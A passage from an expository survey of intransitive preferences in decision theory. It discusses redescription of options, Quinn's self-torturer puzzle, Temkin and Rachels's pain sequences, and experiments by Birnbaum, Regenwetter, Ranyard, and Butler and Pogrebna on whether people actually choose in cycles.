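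Bar-Hillel and Margalit side with Blyth because they think people have a right to pursue what they want, even if it leads to cycles. But they doubt that people in some of his examples want to choose the option most likely to be best. Blyth imagined someone who chooses between apple, blueberry and cherry pie by asking which will probably give him more satisfaction. Suppose the way the pies rank for satisfaction on a given day follows the three finishing orders in the second running example, with apple as A, blueberry as B and cherry as C. When the cafeteria has only apple and cherry, he always takes apple. When it also has blueberry, he takes cherry, because cherry is now the most likely to be best.

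This seems absurd because his enjoyment depends mostly on the pie he eats. As Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out, most people would rather have a delicious pie that isn't the best on the tray than a horrible one that is.

Winning matters more in other cases. Someone may prefer being the best-dressed person in a badly dressed crowd to wearing slightly better clothes among people whose clothes are better still. Even then, few people care only about winning. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that it might be better to lose a limited conventional war than to win a global nuclear one.

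So the right to pursue winning defends the likelier-winner rule only for people like the bettor, who receives a fixed prize for naming the winner and nothing otherwise. But her preferences are transitive, because she prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept this and suggest that perhaps only choices, and never preferences, are cyclic.

### "A when B was available"

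The bettor's cycle disappears when we describe her options more fully, because backing A against B is a different bet from backing A against C. Defenders of transitivity can try the same approach with the cycles that regret produces, by saying that having A when B was available is a different option from having A when C was available.

The three gambles with identical payoffs then become six options. Choosing A over B brings the same mixture of winnings, regret and rejoicing as choosing B over C or C over A, so these three options tie. The three reverse choices, such as B over A, also tie with each other. If two leads of $100 count for more than one of $200, the first three options are better than the second three. The person therefore ranks the six options in two levels, without a cycle.

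The economist Paul Anand objected in 1990 that redescribing options in this way is ad hoc, arbitrary and self-defeating. He returned to the subject with a broader criticism of the arguments for transitivity in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference* (Anand 1993). Baumann shows why redescription can defeat its own purpose, using the diner Fred and his cycle of three meals. Described more fully, Fred has these preferences:

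- spaghetti when compared with pizza, over pizza when compared with spaghetti
- saltimbocca when compared with spaghetti, over spaghetti when compared with saltimbocca
- pizza when compared with saltimbocca, over saltimbocca when compared with pizza

No option appears twice. Transitivity constrains a person's preferences only when an option in one also appears in another, so it doesn't constrain Fred's here. He would still satisfy it if he reversed any of them. If defenders of transitivity may always redescribe options like this, nobody's choices between pairs can ever violate it.

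Baumann considers another redescription, in which Fred prefers getting spaghetti instead of pizza to spending $2 instead of $4, and so on. The result is the same, because each of his preferences again concerns two things that the others do not mention. Anand also showed that redescription can turn transitive preferences into intransitive ones. For example, if somebody prefers W to X, X to Y and Y to Z, and we give W and Z the same name, the three preferences look like a cycle.

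*Getting the Description Right* (Heim 2013) replies that Anand relies on two questionable assumptions. One is that descriptive and normative decision theory are separate. The other is that observable choices are the only basis for describing what a person prefers. The objection to the second assumption is important because we can also ask people what they care about. If the bettor tells us that she wants to win the prize, we have a reason to distinguish her bets by opponent, whether or not this saves transitivity.

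Transitivity also still rules out some preferences in her case, because somebody can offer her a choice between races. If she preferred a 65% chance of the prize to a 60% chance, a 60% chance to a 55% chance, and a 55% chance to a 65% chance, her preferences would form a cycle even under the fuller descriptions.

The regretful person is harder to test. We cannot offer her a choice between having A when only B was available and having B when only C was available, because offering it would make both A and B available, and neither description would still be accurate. Her ordering of the six options rests on what she tells us about her feelings, and her choices alone could not refute it.

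Gustafsson proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if a rational person could care about the difference, which gives a reasonable answer for most of these people. The bettor has reason to care who else is running. A person who will feel regret has some reason to care what she turned down, although Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that she might do better to train herself not to feel it. Fred's pizza costs and tastes the same whether he compared it with spaghetti or with saltimbocca. Unless the rejected meal matters to him in some other way, describing his pizza more fully does not remove his cycle.

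## 1990 onwards: Quinn's self-torturer and unnoticeable steps

Fred's tastes in dinner are unusual, and a defender of transitivity can tell him to change them. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn described a cycle that seems to need only two very common preferences, for more money and for less pain.

A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings. At the start of each week he may try out as many settings as he likes, after which the dial returns to its previous position. He then either leaves it there or advances it by one setting and gets $10,000. He can never turn it back.

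Every week he seems to have a good reason to advance, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. But settings that are far apart feel different, and the highest are so painful that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. Quinn thought that most people are in a similar position, for example because they like to eat but also care about their appearance.

### A cycle of 1,001 settings

The man's strict preferences form a cycle. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to setting 1,000, but he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000.

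If the self-torturer cared only about pain, he would be like Luce's coffee drinker, with intransitive indifference but no cycle. The cycle appears because he breaks each tie in pain by taking the money, and with it the more painful setting, just as the employer who used a lexicographic semiorder broke ties by experience. He ignores differences in pain that he cannot feel, but his rule differs a little from hers because he weighs larger ones against the money, and might well accept a noticeable ache for $2 million.

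Suppose that when he does weigh the pain against the money, he counts the pain at setting n as equal to a loss of $12.50 × n². The pain then grows faster than the money.

| Setting | Money | Pain counts as | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 200 | $2 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 400 | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 600 | $6 million | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |
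| 800 | $8 million | $8 million | $0 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $12.5 million | −$2.5 million |

His preferences among these six settings form an ordering, with 400 at the top. When he compares adjacent settings, however, he counts the added pain as nothing because he cannot feel it. By the same formula, the step from 400 to 401 adds pain worth $10,012.50 and the last step adds pain worth $24,987.50, but he takes the $10,000 each time.

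### Keeping to a stopping point

Quinn's solution is for the man to choose an acceptable stopping point before he starts and keep to it. He could find one by comparing only widely spaced settings, which would lead him to 400 in the example. He does not need to be exact, since stopping anywhere between 380 and 420 costs him at most $5,000 compared with stopping at 400.

In the week when he reaches 400, one more step would bring him another $10,000 and no extra pain that he can feel, so he prefers 401. Under the usual theory of rational choice, people should never forgo what they prefer, all things considered. Quinn disagreed. He thought a reasonable plan still binds a person who correctly foresaw everything that would happen, including the later wish to abandon it. The man knew from the start that he would want to go on to 401, so he has learned nothing that could justify a change.

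This explains why the man has no new reason to abandon the plan, but it is still unclear why the plan should outweigh the reason he has had all along. Gustafsson raised a similar question about the resolute professor.

The philosopher Michael Bratman tried to fill this gap by appealing to regret. On his account, a person should keep to a plan if he expects to regret abandoning it and does not expect to regret keeping it. The man's reason for moving from 400 to 401 will also apply at 401 and at every later setting. If he gives in once, he can therefore expect to continue to 1,000, which he would regret.

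Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), ask why a rational person should expect this. He knows that 1,000 is unacceptable, so he has good reason to think he will stop before reaching it. Suppose he plans to stop at 400 but goes on to 401 and stops there. He has $10,000 more than he planned, and his pain feels the same as it would have at 400. It is hard to say what he did wrong.

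Bratman's argument seems right for people who cannot trust themselves to stop without a plan, just as a former smoker may be right to refuse a single cigarette. But the argument depends on this fact about their psychology, so it gives no reason to stop at 400 to someone who could stop just as easily at 401.

### Can neighbouring settings feel exactly the same?

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that the man is wrong to prefer every step, which would make planning less important. They imagine that he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each sensation as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He then gets a report of how often he used each description at each setting.

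The reports for settings 0 and 1,000 must be very different. If every two neighbouring settings had the same report, all 1,001 reports would be the same, so the report must change at some step. For example, the share of trials in which he answers "moderately painful" instead of "slightly painful" might rise from 3.7% at one setting to 4% at the next. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that he should treat this increase as evidence that the second setting is more painful.

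He would have to try each of the two settings about 64,000 times to have a good chance of detecting such a small difference directly. But he can use far fewer trials to learn how fast the pain grows between distant settings, and estimate from this how much a typical step adds.

He can also compare two neighbours indirectly, using a third setting. Suppose he notices a difference only between settings that are more than 20 apart. He cannot tell 400 from 401, but he can tell 380 from 401 and cannot tell 380 from 400. Quinn hoped to rule out such comparisons by making the steps smaller. Tenenbaum and Raffman prove this is impossible. Suppose whenever the man could not tell a setting from one of two neighbours, he could not tell it from the other either. He cannot tell 0 from 1, so he could not tell 0 from 2, or from 3, and so on up to 1,000. But he can tell 0 from 1,000, so for at least one pair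 of neighbours there must be a third setting that he can tell from one but not the other.

The mistake is easy to make because "he cannot tell them apart" sounds like "they feel exactly the same". The first relation is intransitive, as the coffee cups showed, but the second is transitive, because if A feels exactly like B and B feels exactly like C, then A feels exactly like C. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006), compare the man to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Most small increases in voltage leave the reading unchanged, but if the voltage keeps rising, one small increase will change it from 0 to 1.

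Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the man may care only about how he feels now, which does not include how he would describe the settings at other times. But he will wear the device for the rest of his life. If the reports reflect how he will feel from moment to moment, the difference between 3.7% and 4% is about one more day of moderate pain each year. He will feel that pain, even if he could never detect the difference by comparing the two settings for a few minutes.

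So Arntzenius and McCarthy are right that not every step is painless, but it does not follow that some step adds enough pain to outweigh the $10,000. It would follow if each setting had a single overall value for him, because the changes in value from 0 to 1,000 would add up to a loss, so at least one of them would have to be a loss. But a person with cyclic preferences can deny that the settings have such values. In 1996 the philosopher Erik Carlson revised the case to allow slight differences in pain at some steps. The man accepts that he may feel a little worse, thinks $10,000 is easily worth it, and has the same cycle of preferences as before.

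### A rule that overlooks small differences

Voorhoeve and Binmore answer this version by explaining how he reaches his judgments. They think he follows a rule that Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein had studied, in which a person goes through three stages:

1. If one option is better in both respects, choose it.
2. If the options are similar in one respect but not in the other, ignore the first and decide by the second.
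3. Otherwise, decide in some other way, such as by weighing the two respects against each other.

Neighbouring settings are similar in pain but not in money, so he stops at the second stage and takes the money. He never asks whether the extra pain is worth $10,000. Settings 0 and 1,000 are similar in neither respect, so he reaches the third stage, where the pain decides. (Near the top of the dial, $9.90 million and $9.91 million may also seem similar. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest paying more for the later steps.)

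Like Tversky, they accept the rule as a useful shortcut. But its weakness leads the man astray in Quinn's series, so they advise him to stop using it there and value each setting by comparison with 0. He might decide that setting 11, which comes with $110,000, is as good as receiving $60,000 and staying at 0, but that he would pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 instead of moving to 749, which makes 11 better than 749. He should then rank the settings again by comparison with another one, such as 1,000, and reconsider his answers until the two rankings agree.

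This method would hide any cycle in his preferences. Sums of money always form an ordering, so anyone who values settings in money will rank them without cycles, just as a ranked ballot makes every voter look transitive. Checking the results against other comparisons is a better test, but Voorhoeve and Binmore exclude comparisons that would tempt him to use the similarity rule again, including the neighbouring pairs that produce the cycle.

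They therefore need a separate reason to distrust his judgments about neighbouring settings, and they have a fairly good one. The pain at setting 1,000 is the same whether he gets there in one jump or in a thousand steps, but under his rule it is a decisive reason against the jump and no reason against any of the steps.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the man is making this kind of mistake. People usually correct a bias once it has been explained to them, but a person who understands the self-torturer's problem may still not know which step to refuse. This is not a strong objection, since a person can know that a long sum contains an error without knowing where it is. They also argue that a shortcut can give a wrong answer only if there is a right one, and that the man's own preferences determine how much pain $10,000 is worth to him. Tversky and Baumann disagreed in much the same way about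 whether a rule for comparing options approximates something else.

### One offer or a thousand

Tenenbaum and Raffman think a solution should let the man accept any one of the offers if it came alone, but require him to stop at some point when they come in a series. They describe Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he cannot feel. Many such injections would be unbearable, but he would get only one, so surely he may accept.

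An ordering of the outcomes cannot satisfy both demands if everything else is equal. If the man is right to prefer 400 to 401 when more offers will follow, he must also prefer 400 when none will. But Barry has also earned nothing from his pain, while a self-torturer in equal pain would have collected a fortune, so another $100,000 would probably mean more to Barry. Barry could therefore accept and the self-torturer refuse, even if both ordered combinations of pain and money the same way.

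Their example of a smoker does not involve hidden differences at all. Suppose that each cigarette gives the same pleasure, u, and carries the same independent risk of cancer, p, and that cancer is as bad as losing H units of pleasure. The chance of getting cancer from N cigarettes is at most N × p. If a lifetime of N cigarettes is not worth the risk, then

N × u < chance of cancer × H ≤ N × p × H, so u < p × H.

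So no single cigarette is worth its risk. On these assumptions, under the standard theory the smoker should either never smoke or never stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it must also be rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit. They add that the theory is just as strict about a parent who skips the child's car seat for one short trip. However, the all-or-nothing result about smoking depends on every cigarette being equally enjoyable. Someone who enjoys the first few much more than the rest can smoke those and quit without violating the standard theory.

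### Judging the whole course of action

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution is to assess the self-torturer's choices together. They start from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No particular hour of work is necessary to finish the book, and on a Sunday afternoon the writer might reasonably prefer to read another newspaper article. If she always gave in to this preference, she would never finish. Rationality requires that she work often enough, which she can do without a rule about which hours to work.

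On their view, the self-torturer has two such projects, living a relatively painless life and making enough money. He must stop at a point where he has done acceptably well at both. This requirement also permits him to stop at settings where, considering that week alone, he would do better to go on. If he ends up at 1,000, he has been irrational, even though no single step was irrational. Barry's one injection does not threaten his project of living without much pain, so he has no such permission to refuse the money.

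They can therefore accept the self-torturer's cyclic preferences and still condemn the result of always acting on them. They point out that he would never choose the last setting if he could choose once from all of them. In Rabinowicz's terms, this suggests that the cycle is benign.

*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) replies that a wish to avoid pain is graded, not vague. Less pain is always better, and there is no level at which the man has succeeded and can stop caring. Similarly, a writer usually wants her book to be as good as she can make it, given what else she could do with her time. The earlier table supports this objection. A life at 400 and a life at 600 might both be acceptable, but the first is better by $500,000, and that difference doesn't count in a theory that requires only an acceptable result. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that their theory gives the man no best stopping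 point.

Philosophers also dispute whether the self-torturer's puzzle is only another case of the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. If the puzzle is only a case of this paradox, it gives no special reason to revise the theory of choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman say it is more than that, because the man must decide at each step whether the money makes up for the pain, not just whether the pain has become unbearable. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), argues that this defence fails for most vague projects and also for the self-torturer.

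White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the solution based on plans and the one based on vague projects incomplete. A clear gap in the second is that it permits the man to stop in many different weeks but also to go on in each of them, so it never requires him to stop in any particular week. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that people stop without such a requirement all the time. Somebody who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the internet usually stops browsing in time to finish the memo, without having chosen the moment in advance. This is true, and it shows that people have the skill to stop, but it doesn't explain what reason they have to stop at the moment they do.

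Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, also separates what the man prefers from what he ought to do. He accepts that advancing would always best satisfy the man's preferences, but denies that the man therefore always ought to advance.

### Temkin's and Rachels's pains

Larry Temkin published a related argument in 1996, building on an idea of Stuart Rachels, who published his own version in 1998. Their sequences trade a pain's intensity against its duration. Suppose the first pain is two years of torture, with an intensity of 100, and each later pain is one point less intense but lasts three times as long. The second is six years at 99, which seems clearly worse than the first, and the third is 18 years at 98, which seems worse again. After 99 steps the intensity is 1, about as bad as a mosquito bite, and the pain lasts for more than 10⁴⁷ years. Many people would still choose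 this last pain over two years of torture. If so, the first pain is better than the second, the second is better than the third, and so on, but the last is better than the first.

Arntzenius and McCarthy's reply does not apply to this cycle. They found a difference that the self-torturer had overlooked, but here the person knows at every step that the next pain is slightly milder and much longer, and she judges that the relief is not worth the extra years. She would learn nothing new from repeated trials or comparisons with a third pain. Planning a stopping point does not help either, because she is comparing whole pains, not working through a series of offers.

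Voorhoeve and Binmore's explanation is still somewhat plausible. Intensities of 100 and 99 are similar, so she may be ignoring that difference and deciding by duration alone. But she could also weigh intensity against duration and reach the same answer, since making a torture 1% milder doesn't seem worth tripling its length.

Temkin and Rachels also drew a more radical conclusion than Quinn, who argued only that the self-torturer's preferences are intransitive and still assumed that "better than" is transitive. They suggested that "better than" itself may not be transitive, in which case a person with these cyclic preferences might be judging the pains correctly.

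To avoid this conclusion, a defender of transitivity has to reject at least one of the judgments. One way is to measure how bad a pain is by multiplying its intensity by its length. Another is to multiply the intensity by t/(t + 1), where t is the number of years, so that each extra year adds less than the one before and the total never exceeds the intensity.

| Intensity | Years | Intensity × years | Intensity × t/(t + 1) |
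|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 66.7 |
| 99 | 6 | 594 | 84.9 |
| 98 | 18 | 1,764 | 92.8 |
| 97 | 54 | 5,238 | 95.2 |
| 96 | 162 | 15,552 | 95.4 |
| 95 | 486 | 46,170 | 94.8 |
| 1 | More than 10⁴⁷ | More than 10⁴⁷ | 1.0 |

On the first measure, every step makes things worse, but the mosquito bite is also far worse than the torture. On the second, the bite is far less bad than the torture, as most people would say, and for every pain there is still some slightly milder and longer one that is worse. This does not lead to a cycle, because the reductions in intensity must keep shrinking, and no pain with an intensity below 66.7 is worse than the first. Temkin and Rachels therefore need the stronger claim that a reduction of a fixed size, such as one point, is never worth tripling the length of the pain.

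The second measure contradicts this claim at the step from 162 years to 486, where it makes another 324 years of near-maximal agony less important than a one-point reduction in intensity. That is very hard to accept. The first measure may be easier to defend, because the judgment it contradicts concerns a length of time that nobody can imagine. The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, and a person who says she would prefer 10⁴⁷ years of a mosquito bite may be picturing a few decades.

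## 2007–2026: do people actually choose in cycles?

Quinn, Temkin and Rachels asked readers to imagine choices that nobody could offer them. Psychologists testing whether people choose in cycles have mostly used small gambles, which they can offer repeatedly. But people often change their answers when asked the same question again. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, gave several hundred students every pair of Tversky's five gambles twice in one session, and the students changed about one answer in six.

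Someone with a fixed ordering who sometimes slips will therefore give an occasional cycle. Suppose a woman ranks the options A, B, C and picks the wrong one in each comparison with probability e. She gives a cycle if she gets only the comparison of A with C wrong, or only that comparison right. The chance of this is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

A person who ranks her options consistently may still pick the lower-ranked one by mistake. If this happens with probability e on each choice, independently, her choices among three options form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). If she answers one question twice, her answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is twice as high. So if she changes 18% of her answers when questions are repeated, she should give a cycle for about 9% of the sets of three options. Five gambles contain ten such sets, so on average almost one of them would look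 cyclic each time she went through the questions.

Random errors can also produce cycles that run mostly in one direction. Suppose someone who ranks A over B over C never errs when comparing A with B or B with C, but finds A and C hard to compare and gets them wrong 40% of the time. She will choose A over B, B over C and C over A in 40% of rounds, and never produce the opposite cycle. Around 1990, Loomes, Sugden and their colleagues found that the cycles predicted by regret theory were more common than the opposite cycles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez note that random errors by people with transitive preferences could produce this difference. Even May's 17 cycles could be explained this way, if 38 students ranked the spouses by intelligence and 17 of them erred when comparing A with C. But that is an error rate of 45%, and a student who errs that often hardly has a preference between the two.

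### An adviser who goes to the nearest place

To allow for slips, Tversky repeated each question and tested weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that a person's usual choices between pairs of options do not form a cycle. Occasional slips do not violate this condition, but it can fail if the person's preference ordering changes between repetitions.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a doctoral student called Jim. He meets his adviser three times a week and offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She always picks the one nearer to where she has just been teaching. Her Monday classroom is next to the alumni centre, and the order from nearest to farthest is A, B, C. On Wednesdays the order is B, C, A, and on Fridays it is C, A, B.

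Her three rankings are those of Condorcet's three voters: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Over many weeks she uses each equally often, so she chooses A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. This pattern violates weak stochastic transitivity, and Jim starts to doubt her rationality, but each of her choices follows one of the three rankings.

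The hypothesis that a person has an ordering at every moment, but not always the same one, is called a mixture model. It has its own test. Like each of Condorcet's voters, someone with an ordering holds at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. The average number of these preferences that a person holds is the sum of the three probabilities of choosing that way. So if she always has some ordering,

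P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality. The same reasoning applied to the opposite cycle shows that the sum must also be at least 1.

| Person | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | Fails | Meets |
| Bob's adviser | 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.1 | Meets | Fails |
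| Someone with a fixed cycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 | Fails | Fails |
| Someone who tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | Meets | Meets |

Bob, another student in the example, has an adviser whose choices look more sensible than those of Jim's adviser, but no changing set of orderings could produce them. The adviser prefers B to A at most 10% of the time and C to B at most 10% of the time, so at least 80% of the time he must prefer both A to B and B to C. With transitive preferences, he would then choose A over C at least 80% of the time, but he does so only 70% of the time.

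When people must choose one option from each pair, and there are three, four or five options in total, some mixture of orderings would produce their choice rates if and only if the rates satisfy every triangle inequality. Five options give 20 inequalities, two for each set of three. With six or more options, choice rates can satisfy every triangle inequality and still not fit any mixture of orderings.

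### Cycles that pass the test

A person can satisfy the triangle inequality without having orderings. If she follows the cycle a third of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, her three choice probabilities around the cycle add up to 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1.5 = 2, which the inequality allows.

Opposite cycles can also cancel out in group data. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, imagines a group in which a third of the people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, another third have the opposite cycle, and the rest rank the options X, Y, Z. Two thirds of the group then choose X over Y, two thirds choose Y over Z, and two thirds choose X over Z. These proportions comfortably meet both conditions, even though two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences.

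Birnbaum prefers what he calls a true-and-error model, which uses the answers that people repeat. It assumes that each person has one true set of preferences, with or without a cycle, and chooses against each preference with some probability below one half, which can differ between pairs of options. Suppose 32% of people change their answer when asked again to choose between A and C. Since 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, the error rate is 20%. People who truly prefer A then choose it twice 64% of the time, while people who truly prefer C choose A twice 4% of the time, by making two errors. So if 4% of the group chooses A twice, nobody truly prefers it. If 34% chooses it twice, half the group truly prefers it, because half of 64% plus half of 4% is 34%.

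The same method estimates how many people have a true cycle. Someone with an ordering may give a cycle once by mistake, but is much less likely to give the same cycle again. The method assumes that people's preferences stay the same between rounds, so it would count Jim's adviser as making many errors.

### Tversky's gambles again

Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested the "priority heuristic", a version of the lexicographic semiorder that Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006. It was meant to describe how most people choose between gambles. For Tversky's gambles, it predicts that people will choose the larger prize when the chances of winning differ by less than ten percentage points, and the better chance otherwise. Most people should therefore prefer A to C and C to E, but E to A.

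Most people did not choose in cycles. Of 417 students who saw the prizes and probabilities as numbers, 220 ranked these three gambles in order of their chance of winning (E, C, A) both times. Five students repeated the predicted cycle, and five repeated the opposite one. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 5% had a true cycle. Because $5 had been worth more in 1969, they multiplied the prizes by 100 for another 327 students. Only two of these students repeated a cycle, one in each direction, and the estimate fell to 1%.

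Tversky had shown the chances as discs without numbers. A second experiment with 321 students and a follow-up with 340 people recruited online therefore compared discs alone with discs labelled with percentages. The estimated share of people with a true cycle was 5.8% in both groups that saw only discs, but under 2% in those that also saw percentages. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggest that similar discs may have looked the same to the few people with cycles, rather than that these people deliberately ignored small differences in probability.

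They supported this with two further choices. In one, each gamble gave a 5% chance of its larger prize and otherwise paid its smaller one:

- a risky gamble paying $7.25 or $1.25
- a safe gamble paying $4.25 or $3.25

The other choice offered the same prizes, but with a 95% chance of the larger one. Someone who follows a lexicographic semiorder ignores a probability that both gambles share, so she should choose the risky gamble both times or the safe one both times. But 190 of the 321 students consistently took the safe gamble when the larger prize was unlikely and the risky one when it was likely. So did 26 of the 37 students whose other choices met Tversky's criterion for selecting people prone to cycles. These 26 evidently weighed prizes by their probabilities, which someone following a lexicographic semiorder would not do.

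Regenwetter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reanalysing Tversky's own data. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had shown in 1985 that his statistical test was faulty and that, with a corrected test, only one of his eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction. When they tested the triangle inequalities, six of the eight participants broke at least one, but only one did so by clearly more than chance would explain.

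They also tested the pooled answers from 107 data sets from earlier studies, including May's, and found significant violations in only four. But different people's cycles can cancel out when their answers are pooled, as in Birnbaum's example, so repeated choices by individuals are more informative.

For their own experiment, they recruited 18 students at the University of Illinois without screening them for cycles. Each student compared every pair in three sets of five gambles 20 times:

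- Tversky's gambles, with the prizes adjusted for inflation to between $22.40 and $28
- gambles with equal average winnings of $8.80
- gambles for gift certificates, such as about 40 coffees or 40 film rentals

Unrelated gambles separated the questions to keep students from remembering their earlier answers. At the end, each student played one of the gambles they had chosen. The choice rates violated a triangle inequality in 18 of the 54 sets of answers, but the violation was statistically significant in only two sets, both from the same student. Chance alone could produce two or three such results in 54 tests.

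Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that preferences generally appear to be transitive, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. In simulations, their test detected 77% of randomly selected patterns of choice that no mixture of orderings could produce. But somebody who cycled only a third of the time, or who had no preferences, would often pass. One student gave cycles in 55 of 200 sets of three choices, slightly more than the 50 expected from tossing a coin, and still passed. The experiment does show that hardly any of these students followed a stable cycle.

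### A gradual change or a threshold?

More recent work has revived Tversky's side of the dispute. In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues reanalysed his data and four replications, with 116 participants in all. They compared two explanations of why somebody might choose the gamble with the larger prize when two gambles are close together in Tversky's list, but the one with the better chance of winning when they are far apart.

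The first explanation is a simple additive difference rule. If the gambles are d steps apart, the tendency to take the larger prize is v = a + bd, where a and b vary from person to person, and the probability of taking it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). If b is negative, this probability falls gradually as d rises. The second explanation is a threshold rule, in which the probability has one value up to some number of steps and another beyond it. Both rules allow for slips, and both imply a cycle if the person usually takes the larger prize at short distances and the better chance at long ones.

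For one of Tversky's students, the best-fitting additive difference rule has a = 2.52 and b = −0.98. The table shows how often this student chose the larger prize and how often the student would have chosen it under the best-fitting version of each rule.

| Steps between the gambles | Student's choices | Additive difference rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 74% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 74% |
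| 3 | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% |

The student's choices changed gradually, as the additive difference rule predicts. Ranyard and colleagues found that the additive difference rule best explained the choices of five of Tversky's eight participants and the threshold rule best explained those of one. The other two showed no sign of a cycle. Across all five studies, versions of the additive difference rule that produce a cycle, or choice rates that break a triangle inequality, did better than the threshold rule for about 20% of participants.

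But a gradual change does not rule out thresholds. If the student's threshold was sometimes one step and sometimes three, the average over 20 answers would also fall gradually. Ranyard and colleagues assumed that each person's threshold was fixed. The additive difference rule also does not easily explain people's choices between the safe and risky gambles that Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered. The differences in prizes were the same in both choices and the probabilities never differed, so someone who added up these differences would have had no reason to switch.

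This student's answers also show why the two groups of researchers disagree. Regenwetter and colleagues found the answers compatible with changing orderings, since chance would produce deviations at least as large about a third of the time. Ranyard and colleagues calculated that the answers are roughly 14,000 times as probable under the additive difference rule as under the mixture model.

Both results can be correct. Regenwetter and colleagues asked whether any mixture of orderings could explain the answers, and some mixtures come close. Ranyard and colleagues averaged each hypothesis's fit over all the choice rates it allows. The mixture model allows far more rates than the additive difference rule, and most of them are nothing like this student's. Their method therefore favours the more specific hypothesis when both can fit the data. This is a reasonable way to compare explanations, but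 the particular mixtures that would fit well add little to the mixture model's average. A fairer test would use a mixture model that specified which orderings people are likely to hold.

### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Perhaps Tversky's gambles were poorly suited to finding cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based their lotteries on the cycles that the likelier-winner rule produces. They raised some prizes to allow for people's dislike of risk, and made the riskier lotteries pay more on average. They expected this might also encourage cycles in the opposite direction. One of their eleven sets was as follows.

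| Lottery | Three equally likely prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

X has a 2/3 chance of paying more than Y, Y has a 2/3 chance of paying more than Z, and Z has a 5/9 chance of paying more than X. Someone who follows the likelier-winner rule would therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

A hundred students at the University of Warwick compared the lotteries in pairs, ranked the three lotteries in each set, and later compared all the pairs again. Each student played one randomly selected choice for real money. Butler and Pogrebna expected few cycles in one set, which served as a control, and the students gave cycles there only 6% of the time. In the other ten sets, they gave cycles 26.5% of the time on average. They also changed 32% of their answers between rounds. If they had fixed orderings and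 were equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, that rate of change would imply cycles only about 16% of the time.

The set in the table produced the most cycles. In the first round, 59 of the 100 students gave a cycle, and all 59 preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, the opposite of what the likelier-winner rule predicts. Twenty-six students gave the same cycle again in the second round, while only six repeated an ordering.

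Neither slips nor changing orderings can easily explain this. Someone who has a fixed ordering and slips less than half the time will repeat that ordering more often than any cycle, so a group of such people should repeat more orderings than cycles. If students instead drew a new ordering at random before each question, the triangle inequality would limit the chance of giving this cycle to (2/3)³, or 8/27. The chance of giving it in both rounds would be at most (8/27)², so at most about nine students in a hundred should have done so.

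The triangle inequality alone would have given confusing results. In the first round, 77% chose Y over X, 75% chose Z over Y and 85% chose X over Z. These proportions add to 2.37, well over the limit of 2. In the second round, 42 students gave the same cycle and 18 gave the opposite one. The three percentages were 66%, 54% and 61%, which add to only 1.81, within the limit, although 60 of the 100 students had given a cycle.

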